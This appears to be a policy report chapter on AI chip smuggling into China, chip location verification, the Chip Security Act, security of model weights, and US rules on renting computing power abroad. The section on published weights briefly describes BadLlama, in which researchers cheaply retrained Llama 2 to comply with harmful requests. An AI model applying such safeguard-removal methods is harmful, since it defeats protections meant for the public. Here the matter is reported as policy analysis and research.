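Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on smuggled chips being used in China. For the first, it added up the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

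The increase matters far more than the reduction. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had discovered between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured the real rate. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expected chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling, since investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often trace that smuggler's earlier shipments.

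A rough calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Epoch AI allowed for between half and all of the alleged Supermicro chips having reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed ones. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which reduces this to about 153,000. The total then depends on the share discovered:

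| Share of diverted chips discovered | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's simulation varied all the inputs at once and gave a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that range.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added some chips for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

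The headline figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the interval, but this is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the total for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for counting dealers, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates also use different units. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is consistent with Epoch AI's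 660,000 H100-equivalents because many of the chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

### Three per cent of the world, a third of China

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's. The two shares differ because China has so little of the world's total. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3% of that total, the world has about 22 million. China had obtained about 1.2 million through legal imports and from its own factories. The smuggled chips bring China to almost 1.9 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world's capacity, and make up 35% of China's.

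Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's capacity at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and more than half at the top. Even the top of the range might be tolerable for a policy meant to preserve an American lead, since China would still have only about an eighth of the world's computing power. It would be much worse for a policy meant to keep chips from terrorists, because even one per cent of the median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, more than 400 times the threshold of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

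### The Megaspeed balance

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's bigger customers. Epoch AI quotes reporting that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, as part of hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The formula that nuclear inspectors use for material unaccounted for gives:

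| | Processors |
|---|---|
| Opening stock in 2023 | 0 |
| Plus imports | At least 136,000 |
| Minus reported shipments to others | 0 |
| Minus stock that Nvidia catalogued | About 86,000 |
| Unaccounted for | About 50,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the missing processors, most of them Blackwells, have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. That is more than twice the 48,000 H100s that could reach President Biden's reporting threshold in 60 days.

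A gap this size cannot be the kind of measurement error found in plutonium accounts, but it could have an innocent explanation. Some processors may have been in transit or storage, or Megaspeed may have resold them lawfully. Only someone with access to the serial numbers and sales records could find out.

*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a November 2026 joint statement on Megaspeed by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce had opened a case in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible transshipment of chips. In May 2025 its investigators demanded Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Also in June, US and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed to inspect it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of diverted chips.

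On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. US suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the export rules, and the department will refuse applications by default (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). The listing came 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted the listing for months.

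The allegations remain unproven. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion as its reason for the listing but did not say that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In a statement to Congress on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who attended the closed interview, Huang accepted under oath that somebody had diverted some Nvidia chips to China, which he had previously denied. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, adds that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company.

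### The Supermicro indictment

The largest alleged scheme so far involves servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three people of conspiring to divert the servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Prosecutors allege in an indictment that the defendants arranged for an intermediary company to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than it could have stored or used, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. The most specific allegation is that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, but allows that only half may have arrived. The indictment does not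 prove any of these allegations.

In both cases, the alleged diversion happened after a sale that looked permissible, so an exporter who checked only the destination and the first buyer would have approved the sale. The research group C4ADS (2026) also traced chips through universities and through transshipment in Southeast Asia.

### Signs that the controls still work

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer reportedly charged $103 million for chips that originally cost about $50 million. Buyers would not pay this premium if they could easily get the same chips legally. At double the price, a Chinese company gets half as many chips for its money, even if no smuggler is ever caught.

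The size of Chinese data centres supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites does not measure the national gap, but the size of a single site matters for training because developers usually want their chips close together.

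US chip controls account for only part of this gap. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment also hold back Huawei's production, and the Chinese government has limited purchases of the Nvidia chips that the US permits.

Huawei's chips are replacing American ones in some uses. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Running a finished model on different chips is easier than training one on them, because a company can divide users' questions among many separate groups of chips, while training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

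Chinese developers still appear to want Nvidia's best chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These traces could come from smuggled chips or from chips rented abroad, so they are better evidence of demand than of how developers got access.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

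An exporter could detect diversion sooner if chips reported their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to do this using timing. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. Satellite navigation is less suitable because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

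A server at a known location can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server nearby sends it a message and gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Johor, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through glass fibre, which slows light by a third. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early.

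The smuggler can, however, try to fool a location check by having another machine answer for the chip. A chip proves its identity with a secret key, a number stored inside it, so somebody who extracted the key could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its behaviour, which are harder to copy than a number. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

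If a chip does not respond, its owner may have switched it off, broken it or sold it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends combining timed signals with physical inspections of suspicious cases. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales, so that new owners could not each assume somebody else was keeping track. An independent organisation would run the landmark servers. CSET concludes that such a system would be affordable, produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

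One limit of location verification is its precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which are about a kilometre apart at their closest point. Location verification also does nothing to stop a Chinese company from using a chip over the internet while the chip stays where it should be.

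### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone had diverted a chip.

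The bill lets the department choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could accept inspections, timed signals or a company's own written assurance. These differ greatly in strength. A written assurance would have done little to stop the schemes alleged in the Supermicro indictment, in which the buyer was part of the plan. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. Nuclear inspectors rely partly on surprise visits for this reason.

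In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it, according to Newsroom America.

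On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no date for the requirement to take effect. The software estimates a chip's location from data about the server and from signal delays. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), but Megaspeed alone imported more than that.

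The announcement is strong evidence that chips can report their rough location. It does not show whether those reports can be trusted when the owner is a smuggler, which is the harder question. Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Much of the disagreement over feasibility comes from treating the ability to report a location and the reliability of the report as a single question.

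Critics also fear that tracking could weaken a chip's security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the proposal ignores how companies build, deploy and move chips. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch, a device for disabling chips remotely. This protects owners, but a chip found in the wrong country would keep working.

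The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would further restrict chipmaking equipment.

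If Congress passes the bill in December and the Commerce Department takes the full year that the committee's version allows, the requirement will start at the end of 2027. It would not affect chips that smugglers have already moved.

### Guarding weights against theft

A company can protect its weights from most thieves, but probably not from a determined great power. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with equipment before delivery, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

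| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources the attackers might spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' hackers in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
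| 5 | The most capable states, with theft as a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and expected that reaching it would take at least five years and require help from governments' security agencies. Weights are hard to protect because a company has to use them to earn money from them. It could lock a single copy in a vault with no network connection, but then customers could not use the model. A popular model runs on thousands of chips, often in several data centres, and each copy is another target. Nevo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fewer copies, giving fewer employees access to them and developing hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while a model is running.

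A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic adopted an early form of this limit in May 2025. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief who could send out 10 gigabytes a day without attracting attention would need 100 days, during which the company might notice or move the file. At 100 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 10 days.

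The best-known leaks of model weights happened after developers gave the files to outsiders, and each leak took only one unreliable recipient. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

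Employees can also steal AI technology. In January 2026, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and supercomputers and did not contain model weights, but an employee with access to weights could try the same thing.

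These cases are a poor guide to how often theft succeeds, because they include only those that became known. Inventory records can't reveal that a file was copied, because the original is still there, and a state that had stolen a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who has them. Users copy the file to other sites within hours, and they compress it, retrain it and publish new versions under other names. The developer can delete the original or change its licence, and a court can order a website to remove its copy, but these steps do not remove the copies on private computers.

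Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a published version of Meta's Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities. If a developer discovers such a weakness in a hosted model, it can correct it for everyone the same day, but users of a downloaded model can keep the old version.

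A more promising protection is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with as many as 300 million tokens of text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use hazardous information included in a question. The method also works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. The two are less separate in hacking, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking the software.

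### How long private weights stay ahead

Keeping one model private stops being useful once somebody publishes an equally capable one. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best private ones. By October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

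These comparisons use benchmark scores, and two models with the same score may differ in how much they would help an attacker. They also measure the lag from the date a company releases its private model. Leading developers have stronger unreleased models, so the public is further behind than the published lag suggests. For an attacker, though, the date that matters is when a good enough model becomes available to download, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

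How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on the companies that release them. A few companies publish nearly all the leading open-weight models, and any of them could withhold a model or remove dangerous material from its training data. Chip controls may also lengthen the lag by making such models more expensive for Chinese developers to train, although those developers can rent chips abroad or train on the answers of American models.

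Once a model's weights are public, chip controls do little to stop people from running it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 13 can hold the model. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 chips without registering them. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, so a smuggler would need to deliver only two servers.

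## Can rented computing power be supervised?

A Chinese developer that cannot legally buy Blackwell chips can rent them abroad instead of turning to smugglers. The data centre's owner is well placed to supervise a large rental, but for four years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China, US export rules gave foreign owners almost no reason to do so.

### Why renting was not an export

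Export law deals mainly with things that cross borders. When a developer in Shanghai rents servers in Malaysia, the servers stay in Malaysia. The developer sends them its data and program, trains a model on them, and then downloads the model. The owner of the servers has sold the developer a service, as a laboratory does when it tests a sample sent from abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014. It treated software on American servers the same way. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an export occurred only if a foreign user could download the program or received its code or a licence key. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company could use a chip in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it.

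An advisory opinion only explains how an agency reads its own rules, so the bureau could have changed its reading. It was less clear how far it could regulate rentals, because the 2018 law behind the rules gives it power over the export, re-export and foreign transfer of items, and a rental may be none of these. In May 2025 the bureau took a small step. It left ordinary commercial training lawful but warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use its chips to train a Chinese customer's model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

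### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody publishes a total, but journalists have found some large contracts, including the INF Tech deal in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using chips in Osaka through a third party, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use a much larger number in Malaysia.

| Customer | Owner or location of the chips | Blackwell chips |
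|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 |
| Tencent | Datasection, in Japan | Up to 15,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 planned |

Together these come to about 53,000 Blackwells, or roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. Some may never have gone into service, and journalists have surely missed other contracts.

A larger figure comes from the business that the November 2026 rule disrupted. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of it were three-year Blackwell rentals, it would cover about 96,000 chips at $5 an hour per chip, or 160,000 at $3. That is between 220,000 and 360,000 H100-equivalents. Some of this business may have had nothing to do with Chinese customers, and the count excludes rentals that continued.

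On these figures, renting would add between 6% and 19% to the roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China. The range is too wide to conclude more than that Chinese companies probably rent less computing power than they get from smugglers. Renting may still matter more for leading models, because the rented chips are new and sit together in large clusters, like the ones Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have used to train their best models.

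The US government was also short of information. Stanciuc reported that in August 2026 the bureau was still working out how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The idea goes back to an order President Trump signed in January 2021, after foreign hackers rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreigners who trained large models.

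The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, as well as the names of the account's ultimate owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to tell the department. The department could also have ordered providers to refuse particular customers or whole countries.

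Unlike the scheme Egan and Heim had suggested a few months earlier, the proposal set no minimum rental size for identity checks, so a foreigner renting one small server would have faced the same check as a company renting thousands of chips. Trade groups for cloud companies objected that foreign customers would move to rivals that didn't have to check identities. The objection was fair, because the proposal covered only American providers and their resellers. It would not have applied to an Indonesian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them to INF Tech. The department never completed the rule.

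The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items, as it does for shipments. The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. On 4 December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the Act among legislation "on the way". The day before, Senator Tim Scott had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the Act was not one of them.

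If the Act passed, the department would still have to decide which chip rentals need a licence before anyone was barred from renting, but the Act would make any such rule much harder to challenge in court.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, before the Senate had acted, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a 132-page rule that took effect three days later without the usual advance notice and public comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

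The rule makes possession of a chip conditional on how it will be used, rather than declaring that renting it out is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

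In US export rules, a "transfer" includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item stays in the same building with the same owner. A Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve local banks and later offers a large block of them to Tencent is therefore making a transfer. Morrison Foerster points out that the operator needs a licence for this even if it took no part in the original purchase from abroad. The H200 policy of January 2026 had used a similar method in China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a licence there depends partly on how the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

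Under these rules, a supplier that is aware something is very likely counts as "knowing" it, and cannot protect itself by refusing to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Chip sellers have an interest in how their buyers do this. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

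Suppose that a Malaysian company owns 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000. If it rents 500 of them to ByteDance, the total is 18 million TPP and the company needs a licence, which the bureau will consider case by case. If it rents ByteDance only 300, the total is 10.8 million and it does not need one. Renting another 100 to Tencent would bring the total for the two Chinese customers to 14.4 million. The company would then need a licence only if the bureau adds customers together, and the rule's wording leaves some doubt about that. Its summary refers to "companies" that receive large amounts of computing, but its list of changes refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding up among the main points the industry should comment on before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

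The rule counts linked data centres as one when they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. The company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing ByteDance's chips between two of its own sites that are linked in this way.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This should limit the benefit of a rush to rent that began before the rule appeared, because a reservation signed in early November does not exempt the data centre from the deadline. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese AI companies had been approaching overseas data centres to reserve capacity, and that one large cloud provider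 had discussed doing so.

The separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the customers will be, though American-headquartered companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The requirement controls possession in the ordinary way, but it also lets the bureau question a new data centre about its customers before the chips arrive, when the bureau still loses nothing by refusing a licence.

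The exemption for commercial recommender systems could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems. ByteDance could truthfully tell an operator that it needed 5,000 chips for recommendations, and then use the same chips at night to train a language model.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. An American manufacturer's sale of a chip to an American cloud company is neither an export nor a foreign transfer, so the licence requirement would not apply. If that reading is right, the reasoning of 2009 still protects a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, though US officials can easily question an American provider. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, and the 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify its customer.

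### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. Developers of large models commonly train with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. No cluster reaches its theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported using between 38% and 43% of it when training its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, which gives:

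760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks. A customer just below the US threshold would perform slightly less than a quarter of that many operations in 90 days.

The answer changes if the customer trains with shorter numbers, because TPP multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. A fixed TPP therefore allows twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

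| Numbers used in training | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | About 13 months |
| 8-bit | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | About 6 months |

Replacing the H100s with newer chips would make no difference, because 330 B200s have about the same combined TPP as 760 H100s. This is an advantage of writing the rule in TPP rather than in number of chips.

The EU counts the operations that go into one model, however long they take, while the US rule limits how much computing a Chinese customer can have at any one time. A customer can therefore stay below the US threshold and still exceed the European one by training for longer. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, which impressed American developers on its release in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. The H800 is as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could do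 the same work in about five months. Today's better algorithms would probably shorten that.

A lower threshold would catch more of these projects, but also many more ordinary businesses. Renting 760 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs about $17 million a year, and few Chinese companies that only want a customer-service chatbot or better sales forecasts would spend that much. If the threshold were a tenth as high, reaching it would cost about $1.7 million a year. Many of these companies might spend that, and operators would have to check every one that did.

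### Front companies and new headquarters

The rule covers indirect as well as direct access. A Chinese developer that wants more than 12 million TPP could set up a company in Singapore to rent the chips, but the operator would still need a licence if it knew the developer would use them. The same applies if the customer is a reseller, as in the arrangement through which Tencent used chips in Osaka.

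A careful operator would look for the same warning signs as a bank, such as a new company with no employees that wants $200 million of computing, or a Chinese company paying another company's bills. It could also ask for audited accounts and refuse anyone who will not supply them. These checks would expose a crude front, but would less easily detect a real business whose owners secretly let somebody else use part of its cluster. Megaspeed was a large cloud company with its own data centres, and US officials were still investigating its ownership and customers years after its first big purchases.

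Some companies really do move. The developer of the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A company that did the same today might no longer count as Chinese under the rule if it had no parent in China, even if its founders, staff and investors stayed the same. The bureau could respond by looking at where a company's managers and engineers work, but then operators would have to judge nationality and loyalty instead of checking a registered address. They would make many more mistakes, some of which would harm Chinese people who had left China for good.

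### Splitting an order between providers

A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. None of the ten would cross the threshold or learn about the others, yet the customer would have 7,000 chips.

Splitting the training of one model across separate clusters was impractical until recently, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data after almost every step. Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting each cluster work alone for hundreds of steps before the clusters combine their results. Google DeepMind researchers described one such method in 2023, and the company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a small model, with 10 billion weights, on clusters across three continents. Nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way.

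Splitting is much easier for a company that only wants to run a finished model, because the clusters do not need to exchange data. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and keep running their models overseas. If so, the rule could restrict training, which needs large clusters, but leave running models almost untouched. A government worried mainly about who can train the most capable models would find that tolerable, but one worried about cyberattacks would have more reason to object, since attackers only need to run a model.

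The definition of linked data centres might cover ten sites that a customer joins together over the internet. But an operator needs a licence only if it knows about the link, and it sees only its own end. Operators could find orders split among them by comparing customer lists, ideally with the cryptographic method that Egan and Heim suggest. A government could also find split orders if every provider reported its large Chinese customers to it. A threshold well below 12 million TPP would be appropriate for these reports, because a report burdens a customer much less than a refusal does.

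The rule also does not add up a customer's computing over time. Providers could keep a running total for each customer, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, and report anyone who approached 10²⁵ operations. If providers also shared customer lists, this would deal with customers who spread their computing over time or split it among providers, as long as they used the same identity throughout.

### Data centres with little to lose

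The United States cannot easily fine an operator in another country that has no American business, so its main threat is to withhold the next shipment of chips. That threat works well against a growing company that buys new chips every year, but badly against one that already has all the chips it wants. Such an operator could serve Chinese customers for years before its equipment became obsolete.

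The Bureau of Industry and Security can increase pressure on the operator by adding it to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. It can also pressure the operator's government. The bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export system. A small country that sells a lot to the United States would have to take this threat seriously, but it is less convincing against a large country whose cooperation Washington needs for other reasons.

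Operators can also buy chips that the United States does not control. The bureau's authority over foreign data centres comes from its control of chip exports, so it has little authority over a data centre full of Huawei chips. Few such data centres exist outside China, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers at home. The rule's reach therefore depends on how long American chips remain better and easier to get.

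### Objections from the industry and from other countries

For years, cloud companies relied on the 2009 opinion when signing contracts and building data centres. Morrison Foerster objects that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. If the bureau decides that some were illegal, it could punish companies for doing what its published advice appeared to permit. That would discourage companies from relying on its advice in future, including on how to comply with this rule.

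The companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. The Commerce Department skipped that step, citing its authority under the 2018 export control law, according to CyberScoop. A long consultation might have given Chinese companies more time to rent, but they were already trying to reserve capacity before the rule appeared. Since existing rentals had a 90-day deadline, the bureau could probably have allowed a few weeks for comments on the threshold and the definition of linked data centres without losing much.

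Southeast Asian governments have a different complaint. A Singaporean bank or university with no Chinese connections may now have to wait for an American licence before its supplier can import new chips, while an American cloud company building next door does not. Garekar warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) said it could damage the region's reputation and its plans for AI.

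Singapore has not defended the companies that rent computing power to China. Its government said it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, is instead seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

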